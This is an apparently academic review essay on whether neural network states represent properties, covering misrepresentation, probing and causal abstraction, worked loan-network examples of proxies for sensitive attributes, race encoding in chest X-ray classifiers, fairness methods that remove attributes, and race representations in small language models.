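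These examples show that a representation can be wrong without causing failure. This is a fair warning about the corrective edit, since a state might be wrong without making the output worse, and Harding allows for this. But the examples don't show that something can be a representation without being capable of error. The second map supports Yetman's point only because it is wrong about most of Toronto, and Harding's criterion requires only that a representation can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the criterion, calling it redundant for the paper's purpose of determining when a language model has beliefs.

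Deflationary views go further and treat talk of representation as a convenience for people who build models of brains or networks. On these views, we say that an activation represents a plural subject because that description helps explain why the network writes "are". The activation can then be wrong only relative to the job we assign it in that description. Frances Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) defends deflationism. Baker and colleagues don't adopt a deflationary theory, but they think the question of what really counts as a representation matters much less once we see how many notions of representation scientists use for different purposes. They add that we can still ask whether a brain really has the structure that a given description attributes to it.

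That last question has a factual answer for networks too. Two researchers may reasonably disagree about whether to call a direction a representation of grammatical number, but not about whether moving an activation along it changes the verb. A deflationist gives up the idea that further experiments must reveal one correct content.

### A simple algorithm with exceptions

In causal abstraction, the algorithm specifies what value each variable should have, so the standard for error depends on which algorithm we choose, as Geiger, Harding and Icard show. They imagine a network that almost perfectly follows the algorithm for comparing shapes and faces. One mismatched pair, say two different faces, puts the network into the state it normally has for matching pairs, and it gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that it misrepresented the faces as the same.

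However, the network exactly implements another algorithm, whose variable takes the value "same" for matching faces and also for this one pair. The network only approximates the simpler algorithm. According to the exact algorithm, the variable had the correct value for this pair, so nothing inside the network was in error. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, since the value counts as an error only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its slightly worse fit.

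Researchers often prefer a simple algorithm to one that matches the model exactly. No algorithm in the price experiment matched Alpaca perfectly, so anyone who says that Alpaca misrepresented whether an amount was above the lower limit has already made this choice.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons to prefer a simple algorithm. It may predict behaviour better in new cases, and it compresses what we know about a network into a short description. A larger system may also treat the network's wrong answers as errors and correct them, so that the simple algorithm describes what the network is moving towards.

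We can test the argument from compression by counting bits. Suppose that there are 20 facial expressions, which give 380 ordered pairs of different expressions, and that the network treats the two expressions in one of these pairs as the same. An exact description of the network's behaviour states the simple rule and names the exception, and naming the exception takes log₂ 380, or about 8.6 bits. We need those bits whether we call the exception a mistake by the network or a clause in its algorithm, so compression doesn't favour the simple rule. Prediction doesn't favour it either. The simple rule and the rule with the exception agree about every other pair, including pairs with new expressions, and only the rule with the exception is right about the remaining pair.

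Now suppose that the network treats any two faces as the same if both have open mouths, and that 8 of the 20 expressions do. Listing the 56 exceptions to the rule "same expression" takes about 225 bits. A revised rule, "same expression, or both mouths open", needs only about 20 bits to specify which expressions have open mouths. It also predicts how the network will treat a new open-mouthed face. We should therefore conclude that the state never stood for sameness of expression, and so was not wrong about it.

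Simplicity and prediction are therefore good grounds for choosing between rival rules, but they can't make an isolated exception an error. That requires some further fact, which additional training might provide. If training removed the exception and left the rest of the comparison intact, the network would have moved towards the simple algorithm, as we would expect from the argument from correction. But training moves a network towards whatever its objective rewards, so the standard for error again comes from outside the network's present workings. If nobody trains the network again, that standard must come from its history or from our own purposes.

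### Flies or dark dots?

People who agree that a state can be wrong may still disagree about what it is wrong about. The classic case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies or other prey in its normal surroundings. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to moving dark spots and triggers the snap. Baker and colleagues report that researchers still debate whether the state there represents food or small moving objects. A frog that snaps at a moving pellet has made a mistake if the state represents food, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog was right about the pellet and was only unlucky that it wasn't food.

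Appealing to function doesn't settle whether the frog represents food or dark dots. Snapping at dark dots helped the frog's ancestors because the dots were usually food, so selection favoured a response to both. Millikan emphasises the systems that consume a representation, which favours food, since that is what the frog's digestion needs. Karen Neander emphasises the system that produces the representation, and the frog's eye and brain can detect only something small, dark and moving. Harding observes that supporters of accounts like Neander's usually deny that a state misrepresents because the environment is uncooperative, for example when it is full of pellets.

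Behavioural experiments don't show what the frog's state represents either. Baker and colleagues discuss studies in which frogs reportedly attacked cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms. This suggests that frogs detect prey by shape and movement, but someone who thinks the state represents food can say that the frogs mistook the cutouts for food.

### When two properties always occur together

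The same problem arises in a network whenever two properties coincide throughout the data. If every plural subject in a set of sentences ends in "s" ("the dogs") and no singular subject does ("the cat"), the labels for "plural" and "ends in s" are identical. Training a probe on either property is then the same, so accuracy, selectivity and description length can't show which one the probe found. Any method that uses these labels to erase one property will also erase the other.

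Interchange interventions have the same limitation. Suppose one algorithm chooses "are" when the subject is plural, and another chooses "are" when the subject ends in "s". Since their variables have the same value on every input, a swap from any source gives both algorithms the same new value, and they predict the same verb. Their IIA is therefore equal for every network and every alignment map. Harding's tests require an edit that changes one property while leaving the other alone, but no edit can do this because the probe for number and the probe for endings are the same probe.

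To make progress, researchers need inputs that separate the two properties, which is one of Harding's recommendations. They can learn an alignment map on the original sentences, keep it fixed, and swap from new subjects into "the cat":

| Source | Plural? | Ends in "s"? | Verb if the state carries number | Verb if it carries the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dogs | yes | yes | are | are |
| the children | yes | no | are | is |
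| the bus | no | yes | is | are |

If swapping in the state from "the children" changes the verb to "are", and swapping in the state from "the bus" leaves it as "is", the state carries more than whether the noun ends in "s". But it may still carry something other than grammatical number, such as how many objects the sentence is about. Testing "the scissors" would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because a pair of scissors is one object with a plural name. Each new set of inputs can rule out an alternative interpretation that somebody has thought of, but others remain.

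Separating inputs are also deliberately unusual. Baker and colleagues warn that we learn little from the studies with cardboard if frogs use different mechanisms in unnatural conditions. Similarly, nothing in the training of a network that has seen only subjects like "dogs" and "cat" favours number over the ending. How the network extends its code to "children" may therefore not show what the state stood for before. A function-based account may then have to leave the content indeterminate, even if the network treats "children" as plural.

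For some pairs of properties, no input can show which one a network represents. A vision model receives pixels, so a photograph of a dog and a generated image with the same pixels produce the same activations. No probe or swap can therefore show whether a state represents dogs or that arrangement of pixels. Someone who holds a function-based account might answer "dogs" because training rewarded the model for naming the animals in photographs. Someone else could reply that training rewarded the model for sorting pixels, since every label came with an arrangement of them.

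## What do the methods report when a sensitive attribute acts only through correlated features?

When two properties coincide on every input, no test can show which one a network uses. A sensitive attribute and its proxies usually coincide on only most inputs, so researchers can tell them apart by looking at the inputs where they differ. But a score averaged over all inputs gives those cases little weight, and a network that has never received the attribute can appear to compute it.

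### A loan network that receives a postcode and an income

In an invented example, a bank uses a network to decide on loans. Its applicants belong to two equally large groups, A = 0 and A = 1, but the network never receives A. It receives a postcode X, which is 0 or 1 and matches A for 90 per cent of the applicants in each group. It also receives an income Z, which is 1 (high) or 0 (low) with equal probability, whatever the applicant's group or postcode. The network approves an application when X and Z are both 1, so it approves 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of group 1 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of group 0.

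Suppose the network has a hidden layer of two neurons, one copying X and the other Z, and approves an applicant when X + Z is more than 1.4. An auditor knows each applicant's group but not how the network works.

The auditor starts with a probe for A. The best probe uses the first neuron and predicts A correctly for 90 per cent of applicants, so A is decodable.

Next, the auditor erases A with LEACE, which makes the average activation the same for both groups. Here that means replacing the first neuron's activation with its overall average, 0.5. The sum is now 1.5 for every applicant with a high income and 0.5 for everyone else, so the network approves half of each group. A quarter of the decisions change and the gap between the groups disappears. But LEACE has also erased the postcode completely, and erasing X instead would have given the same result, so the test can't show whether the network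 used A or X.

Finally, the auditor tries causal abstraction, with an algorithm that approves when A and Z are both 1. The auditor matches the variable for A to the first neuron. After a swap, the network combines the source's postcode with the base's income, while the algorithm combines the source's group with the base's income. Their outputs differ only if the base has a high income and the source's postcode doesn't match the source's group. This happens for 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of pairs, so the IIA is 95 per cent. An algorithm with a variable for the postcode has an IIA of 100 per cent.

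An IIA of 95 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems. If the algorithm's variable were a coin toss, its answer would still agree with the network's for 75 per cent of pairs, because a low income leads to rejection whatever the coin shows. An auditor who tested only the algorithm with A might still accept it, since trained networks rarely match any algorithm perfectly.

### Applicants whose postcode doesn't match their group

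The auditor can distinguish the two algorithms by looking only at the 10 per cent of applicants for whom A and X disagree. The auditor uses these applicants as the sources for swaps.

| Test | All applicants (%) | A and X disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the probe for A | 90 | 0 |
| IIA of the algorithm with A | 95 | 50 |
| IIA of the algorithm with X | 100 | 100 |

The probe is wrong about all of these applicants because it relied on the postcode. The auditor has to use the original probe for this test, since a probe retrained on these applicants alone would learn that A is the opposite of X and score 100 per cent. The algorithm with A now agrees with the network only when the base has a low income and both reject.

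This check needs applicants whose postcode does not match A, and there may be few. If the postcode matched A for 99 per cent of applicants, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such applicants.

The auditor can also hold the proxy fixed and probe again. Among applicants with X = 1, the first neuron is always 1 and the second depends only on income, so the activations contain nothing that distinguishes the groups. Accuracy is misleading here because nine in ten of these applicants belong to group 1, and a probe that always predicts "group 1" therefore scores 90 per cent. Its AUROC is 0.5, which correctly shows that it separates the groups no better than chance.

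All of these scores depend on the population as well as the network. If the bank uses the same network in a town where postcodes are unrelated to group membership, the probe's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the IIA for A falls to 75 per cent and the network approves a quarter of each group.

### Does group membership affect the decision?

If the postcode stays fixed, A has no effect on the decision. Two applicants with the same postcode and income get the same decision whatever their groups, so A's direct effect, as mediation analysis defines it, is zero.

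Whether A has an indirect effect through the postcode depends on why postcodes differ. Suppose A is religion. If landlords on one side of town turn away members of one religion, then religion affects where people live and, through that, whether they get a loan. If this fully explains the difference in postcodes, the indirect effect of belonging to group 1 rather than group 0 is 45 − 5 = 40 percentage points. But if people get both their religion and their home from their parents, and an adult who converts stays in the same house, then religion doesn't cause the postcode and its indirect effect is zero.

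The two cases differ in the housing market, but the bank's data and network could be exactly the same in both, so no probe, patch or swap can tell the cases apart.

Some philosophers and statisticians doubt that the question makes sense for race. Madras, Creager and colleagues review the dispute in *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (2019). The statistician Paul Holland argued that there is "no causation without manipulation", so an attribute that nobody could change can't be a cause. Sen and Wasow reply that race is made up of many parts, some of which could in principle change. VanderWeele and Robinson propose interpreting an effect of race as the effect of changing things related to it. The auditor could then ask what would happen if group 0 had the same mix of postcodes as group 1. Its approval rate would rise from 5 to 45 per cent, whatever had caused the difference in postcodes. Madras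 and colleagues consider effects of immutable attributes meaningful and especially useful for questions of fairness.

### Three proxies in one state, or in three

Real inputs usually contain several proxies. In a second invented example, a network receives an applicant's postcode, school and first name. Each of them points to the right group 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If we go by the majority, we are right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

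0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

A pooled network computes this majority vote in an early layer and passes on only the result, as a single state that is 1 or 0. It adds 4 points to the applicant's score if the state is 1. A separate network keeps the three proxies in three neurons, without computing a vote. It adds 3 points if the postcode points to group 1, 2 if the school does and 1 if the name does.

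A probe predicts A from both networks with the same accuracy, 89.6 per cent. In the pooled network, it reads the result of a majority vote over the three clues. In the separate network, the probe computes the vote itself, since the majority is the best guess of A from three equally reliable clues. This is a known problem with probing, because a probe can finish a computation that the network has not done.

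To tell the networks apart, the auditor can exchange one proxy's contribution for another's and see whether the score changes.

| Proxies that point to group 1 | Majority | Score, pooled network | Score, separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and school | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| School and name | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose an auditor runs each network on an applicant whose school and name point to group 1, but copies in the layer's activation from an applicant whose school and postcode do. This replaces the name's contribution with the postcode's. The pooled network's score stays at 4 because the vote comes out the same, while the separate network's score rises from 3 to 5. If the auditor instead copies in the activation from an applicant for whom only the postcode points to group 1, the score drops from 4 to 0 in the pooled network and stays at 3 in the separate one.

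If the separate network gave every proxy 2 points, the first swap would no longer distinguish it from the pooled network. The auditor would then have to compare applicants with two proxies pointing to group 1 to applicants with three. The pooled network would give both the same score, but the separate network would give them 4 and 6.

There is a better case that the pooled state represents A than that anything in the separate network does, because the later layers depend on the combined evidence and not on which features supplied it. But when most of the three features indicate the wrong group for an applicant, the network treats the applicant as a member of that group. The disjunction problem then arises again, because we could say either that the state misrepresents A or that it correctly represents "at least two of the three".

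### Race in medical images

Much of the research on whether real networks use a sensitive attribute concerns X-rays. The question became urgent when Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that disease classifiers were consistently more likely to call ill patients healthy if they came from under-served groups.

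A possible explanation is that the classifiers recognise a patient's race. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could do this from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and the networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. They still did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

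Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible proxies for race in two ways. First, they predicted race from the proxies alone, with an AUROC of 0.55 for body-mass index, at most 0.61 for diagnoses, and at most 0.65 for a combination of age, sex, disease and build. Second, they held proxies fixed. The networks still scored 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body-mass index, and 0.91 to 0.95 among patients with no disease finding. Fixing the postcode in the loan example reduced the probe to guessing, but fixing these proxies hardly changed the networks' scores, so neither body-mass index nor disease can account for most of the result.

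Gichoya and colleagues go further in their abstract and state that the networks' detection of race is not due to proxies. Their experiments can't show that, because researchers can only control for proxies they have thought of and measured. The paper defines race as a social construct, so the networks must be detecting something in the image that correlates with race, which the researchers could not identify. They also report a lower AUROC, 0.75, for a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may play some part.

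*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but that their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race through known confounders, features that tend to differ between racial groups in large populations. These confounders are proxies, much like the postcode in the loan network.

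In both studies, the researchers trained networks to predict demographics. The results show that medical images contain information about race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. None of these results shows that a network trained to detect disease uses this information. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, though they acknowledge that they did not measure any new disparities.

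### Do disease classifiers use what a probe can read?

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined the disease classifiers directly by freezing a classifier and replacing its last layer with a probe for race. They did the same with networks that could not have learned about patients' race. The table gives the probe's AUROC for each racial group on one of their two datasets.

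| What the frozen network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe predicted race as well from the features of a network that had never been trained on X-rays as from those of the disease classifier. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses race. It may not even be necessary, since a network can use information that a linear probe misses.

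They then looked for signs that the network used race to detect disease. They trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and it detected disease about as well as the ordinary disease classifier, which suggests that race added nothing useful. They also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. In the combined network, sex varied mainly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. In the ordinary disease classifier, plots of the activations showed no clear pattern by race.

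Glocker and colleagues infer from this that race and disease are largely unrelated in the network's output. The evidence is only suggestive, because none of these tests alters an activation. The last layer can give weight to several directions at once, so race could affect the output even if it varied along its own direction. They rightly say only that they found no strong evidence that the network uses race. Their statistical tests did find an association between race and some of the network's outputs.

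They also showed that some of the disparities came from the test data. In one dataset, the racial groups differed in size, age and rate of disease. The classifier wrongly called Black patients healthy more often than other patients. When they resampled the dataset to even out these differences, that error rate fell to the same level as for the other groups. A disparity remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The classifier detected 72 per cent of cases in Black patients, against 78 per cent in White and 80 per cent in Asian patients.

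In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used about 230,000 X-rays and six pretrained image models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's activations to detect each of ten findings. They then removed one patient characteristic at a time from the activations, by subtracting the part that a linear function of the characteristic could predict, and retrained the classifier.

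| Characteristic | AUROC of a probe for it | Loss of AUROC in detecting findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three to decode and made the most difference. Across 24 characteristics, the strength of a characteristic's association with a finding among the patients was the best predictor of the loss. It explained about half of the variance, and adding the probe's score explained less than one per cent more.

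The small loss for race doesn't quite show that the original classifiers ignored race. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could learn to get the same result from the remaining features. A probe with hidden layers could also still predict race from the altered activations, with an AUROC of 0.91. However, when Kim and colleagues repeated the removal with a nonlinear method for five of the characteristics, sex and race again mattered least.

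A large loss would not have shown that a classifier used race either. Kim and colleagues state that their measure can't distinguish reliance on a characteristic from reliance on image features that correlate with it. The loan network is an extreme case, in which removing A also removes the whole postcode.

Removing race also barely changed the gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. When the researchers removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat, which correlate with race in these patients, the gap grew to 0.079, and it stayed there when they also removed race. They think the gap reflects differences between the groups in how findings appear and how common they are, along with chance variation in the smaller groups.

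### What happens when researchers remove the attribute

Nonetheless, many methods for making classifiers fair try to remove the sensitive attribute from a network's activations. For example, *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to divide its activations into a "Fair Space", which should be independent of the attribute, and a "Sensitive Space", which absorbs the rest. The classifier receives only the Fair Space. The main goal is demographic parity, meaning that a classifier gives each outcome at the same rate in every group.

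Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, argue that this aim is often a mistake. An attribute can be decodable simply because the thing the network is supposed to predict is more common in one group than in another. Let Y be 1 for patients with a disease, let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups who have it, and suppose that the activation z depends only on whether a patient has the disease. The activations in group a are then distributed as

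p(z | a) = πₐ p(z | Y = 1) + (1 − πₐ) p(z | Y = 0).

The groups differ only in the proportions of the mixture, but a probe can use that difference to predict group membership better than chance. Suppose two equally large groups have disease rates of 30 and 10 per cent, and the network detects the disease perfectly and records nothing else. A probe that predicts the first group for sick patients and the second for healthy ones correctly classifies 30 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, or 60 per cent overall. To prevent this, we would have to make the network worse at detecting the disease.

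How much worse follows from a bound that Parikh and colleagues take from earlier work. If no information about the group remains, the classifier must give a positive result to the same share q of both groups. A group with disease rate πₐ then has an error rate eₐ of at least |q − πₐ|, since every surplus or missing positive is a mistake. Adding up the two groups gives

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If 30 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second are sick, a classifier that gives positive results at the same rate in both groups must have error rates that add up to at least 20 per cent. For example, if it gives a positive result to 10 per cent of each group, it can be right about everyone in the second group but must miss at least two thirds of the sick patients in the first.

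To test the argument, Parikh and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of removal. Full removal makes the activations of the two groups alike overall. Removal within classes makes them alike only among people with the same true label, so a probe can still use differences in how common each label is in the two groups. One of their datasets was Adult, a standard benchmark drawn from US census records. They increased the difference in label frequency between its groups by deleting half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer.

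| Measure on Adult | Ordinary training | Full removal | Removal within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the task | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| AUROC of the best probe for the attribute | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| The same, among people with the same label | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Gap in the rate of positive predictions | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Full removal almost eliminated the gap in positive predictions, as intended, but the network got worse at its task. The gap in error rates, which compares people who have the same true label, also grew from 0.28 to 0.40. It grew because groups with different rates of positives can only look alike overall if the network treats some positives in one group like negatives in the other. This also explains why a probe could still predict the attribute well among people with the same label. Removal within classes harmed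 task performance much less and reduced the gap in error rates to 0.08.

The other results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Full removal widened the gap in error rates on four of five datasets of this kind, but narrowed it on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants. On two chest X-ray tasks, removal roughly halved the gap, from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.09 to 0.05, and lowered task AUROC by only 0.01. The probes still scored 0.62 and 0.64 on these tasks, so the removal was incomplete. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies also reported benefits because their methods removed only part of the attribute, which can help.

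Removal within classes also has drawbacks. If patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of the disease, making the groups alike means giving different severities the same activation. After removal, a risk score of 0.3 may also correspond to different actual risks in the two groups. On Adult, the gap between predicted and actual rates differed by 0.02 between the groups after ordinary training, 0.15 after removal within classes and 0.23 after full removal.

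Parikh and colleagues also distinguish a group-independent activation from a model that would give the same prediction if we changed only someone's group. The loan network is such a model, since it doesn't receive A and would treat two applicants with the same postcode and income alike. But its activations still depend strongly on A. To make them independent of A, the bank would have to stop the network from using postcodes or have it treat the same postcode differently for each group.

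### Decodability as a warning

There is also evidence that the better a probe can read demographics from a network, the less equally the network treats groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on one set of chest X-rays, varying the task, training method and settings. They measured how well a probe could read an attribute from each network and how much the network's error rates differed between groups. The correlation between the two measures was 0.82 for age when the task was identifying healthy patients, 0.71 for race when it was detecting pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex when it was detecting collapsed lungs.

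In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) test for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. They check whether unfairness rises with the decodability of the sensitive attribute across many versions of a network. Such a correlation is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a single probe result.

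Yang and colleagues concede that a network may encode an attribute without using it, but they interpret their correlations as a sign that the networks take demographic shortcuts. The correlations don't establish this, because a change in training settings could affect both quantities without one causing the other. But an intervention gives their interpretation some support. Training methods designed to correct demographic shortcuts, including one that removes group information from the activations, closed much of the gap in error rates while detection stayed about as good. This agrees more with Parikh and colleagues' X-ray results than with their results on Adult.

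Parikh and colleagues' own results add to the concern. Unequal rates of disease can't help a probe that compares only people with the same label, yet after ordinary training such a probe scored 0.99 on Adult and 0.98 on both X-ray tasks. The networks held far more information about the attribute than was needed to predict the label. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a real risk of shortcuts, and recommend reducing the information to what accurate and fair prediction requires. But the networks may not use the excess, as with the race information in a network trained on everyday photographs.

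The probe's warning about the loan network would be correct in one respect, since the groups do have very different chances of approval. But the auditor needs to know applicants' groups to train the probe, and could use the same records to compare approval rates directly. A probe is more useful if its results predict how a network will behave where nobody has such records. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks that had been fairest on the original data were often no longer the fairest, and choosing those that encoded the least about demographics often gave fairer results.

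## What has been found about race and gender inside language models, and does relying on a proxy count as using the attribute?

A prompt may state that someone is a woman or is Black, or it may only give a clue, such as a name, job or language. Researchers first used mediation analysis to trace how such cues affect a language model's output, and Vig and colleagues applied it to gender bias in 2020. A test might compare "The nurse said that" with "The man said that". A researcher copies one neuron's activation from the second prompt into the first and measures the change in the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word.

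This shows which components transmit the effect of changing the word, but not what information they encode. "Nurse" and "man" differ in more than gender, so a neuron with a large indirect effect may be responding to the occupation. More recent studies have looked for internal states that encode the attribute itself.

### A subspace learned from applicants' names

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for representations of race in two small models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. In the admissions task, the model receives an applicant's name, grades, number of clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and outputs whether a university should admit them. In the hiring task, it receives a name, years of experience, a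 degree and a number of referrals, and outputs whether to offer a job. The profiles don't mention race, but names such as Scott, Deandre, Gustavo and Mei suggest it. There are 100 names for each of four groups.

To measure bias, the researchers give the model the same qualifications with a name from each of four groups and record each decision as 1 or 0. They take the standard deviation of the four decisions, average it over all profiles and multiply by 100. A profile scores 50 if the model accepts two groups and rejects two, about 43 if one group differs from the other three, and 0 if all four get the same answer. Gemma's average in admissions was 13.54, so the name must have changed the decision for 27 to 31 per cent of profiles. The score includes the effect of any difference between the names, even differences unrelated to race.

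Telling the models in the prompt not to discriminate didn't help. Gemma's bias score in hiring rose from 8.55 to 20.34, and LLaMA accepted nearly everyone.

DAS needs an algorithm that predicts what each swap should do. Nguyen and Tan used the model's own answers as the predictions, to avoid inventing a rule for weighing grades against clubs. In one of their examples, Gemma admits Scott to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters, but rejects the same profile under the name Deandre. If a subspace of the activation contains the information about the name that affects the decision, copying that subspace from Deandre's prompt into Scott's should also produce a "no". Nguyen and Tan trained the subspace to reproduce such answers as often as possible.

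The match was best at the last token of the prompt, where interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 85 per cent for Gemma in admissions and 84 per cent in hiring. For LLaMA it was at most 74 per cent. Chance is about 50 per cent. Swapping the subspace worked better than swapping the whole activation, which would also bring over the other applicant's qualifications. The subspaces were large, however, using 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072.

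Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the bias by race averaging, which replaces the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace with its average over all groups. The table gives the percentage of applicants each model accepted.

| Model and task | Asian | Black | Latino | White | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 | 13.54 |
| After averaging | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 | 5.75 |
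| Gemma, hiring | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 8.55 |
| After averaging | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 5.31 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 56.0 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 14.20 |
| After averaging | 50.0 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 9.58 |
| LLaMA, hiring | 83.0 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 50.0 | 26.79 |
| After averaging | 19.8 | 68.8 | 54.5 | 84.5 | 37.84 |

Averaging reduced Gemma's bias score by 57 per cent in admissions and 38 per cent in hiring. It reduced LLaMA's bias score in admissions by 32 per cent, but reversed the order of the groups, so that White applicants did best and Asian applicants worst. In hiring, it made LLaMA's bias worse.

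These reversals show that the subspace is missing much of the information LLaMA takes from a name. Averaging makes that part of the activation the same for every applicant, so any remaining difference between groups must come from the rest of the activation or from later layers that process the name again. In LLaMA's hiring decisions, the remaining difference is 65 percentage points.

### Race or features of names?

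Nguyen and Tan trained what they call a "race subspace" to reproduce the effect of changing a name, but a name may also suggest a person's sex, age or social class, and it may be common or rare. If Gemma favoured common names, and the White names on the list were more common than the others, DAS could find a subspace for how common a name is and score just as well. A parasite feature could also produce a high IIA.

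If the subspace represents race, swapping it should still work when the same facts about an applicant appear in a different format, or when the prompt states the applicant's race instead of giving a name. Nguyen and Tan tested both with the subspace found in Gemma on the admissions task. In both cases, swapping it did no better than swapping a random subspace.

Race averaging also transferred badly to other prompts. When the profile was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, it cut Gemma's acceptance rate from 41 to 4 per cent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, race averaging reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation reduced it almost as much, to 5.05.

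The transfer from admissions to hiring is only weak evidence that the two tasks share a representation of race. The researchers count it as a success because averaging lowered the hiring score from 7.28 to 2.67, but removing 500 random dimensions also lowered the score, to 3.95, with a similar rise in acceptances.

Gemma's decisions also changed when the prompt stated race instead of signalling it through names. With names, Gemma favoured White applicants and admitted 62 per cent of them. When the prompt described applicants as White, it admitted only 19 per cent, against 57 to 71 per cent of the other groups. If one internal state represented race and affected the decision in the same way regardless of what produced it, a White name and the word "White" should have pushed the decision in the same direction.

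Even so, the different prompts may have something in common. Nguyen and Tan learned a subspace from prompts that stated race and applied it to names. This reduced bias from 12.04 to 4.41 and did better than the controls, although acceptances rose by 12 points. Transfer from the bulleted list to the paragraph also worked moderately well.

The failures may also be due to the search rather than the model. The researchers learned 500 directions in Gemma's activations, which take about a million numbers to describe, from only 2,000 pairs of prompts, all in one format. Gemma might also encode race in every prompt but along different directions. Nguyen and Tan interpret their results this way and conclude that race representations are specific to the task.

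That interpretation assumes that each subspace represents race in its own setting, which the experiments don't establish. They show that Gemma's decisions depend on something it takes from names, and that the subspace for one kind of prompt contains part of it. One could test whether this is race by finding two White names that Gemma treats differently, perhaps Scott and Connor. If the subspace carried only race, its state would be the same for both names, so swapping that state shouldn't change the decision even though swapping the names does.

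### Neurons that raise the word "Asian"

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for race in single neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined a probe with an intervention.

1. Train a linear probe on the final layer to predict which racial group a text is about. This gives a direction for each group.
2. Search the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output points in nearly the same direction.
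3. Check which words each neuron makes more likely, and keep the neurons whose words fit the group.
4. Change these neurons' activations and see whether the model's answer changes.

The researchers used toxic statements about minority groups and sentences from hospital notes. Some notes mention race directly ("42 yo AA female", where AA means African American), while others contain only indirect cues, such as a patient's need for a Spanish interpreter.

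Probes trained on notes that mentioned race directly gave directions for words such as "Asian" and "African", while probes trained on notes with indirect cues gave directions for countries and languages. In all three models, the direction for White patients raised words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most frequent language among the White patients in the notes.

Hu and colleagues infer that the models encode race through several pathways, some geographic or linguistic. But the researchers themselves labelled the Russian speakers "White". A model that encoded countries and languages without grouping them into races could have produced the same probes.

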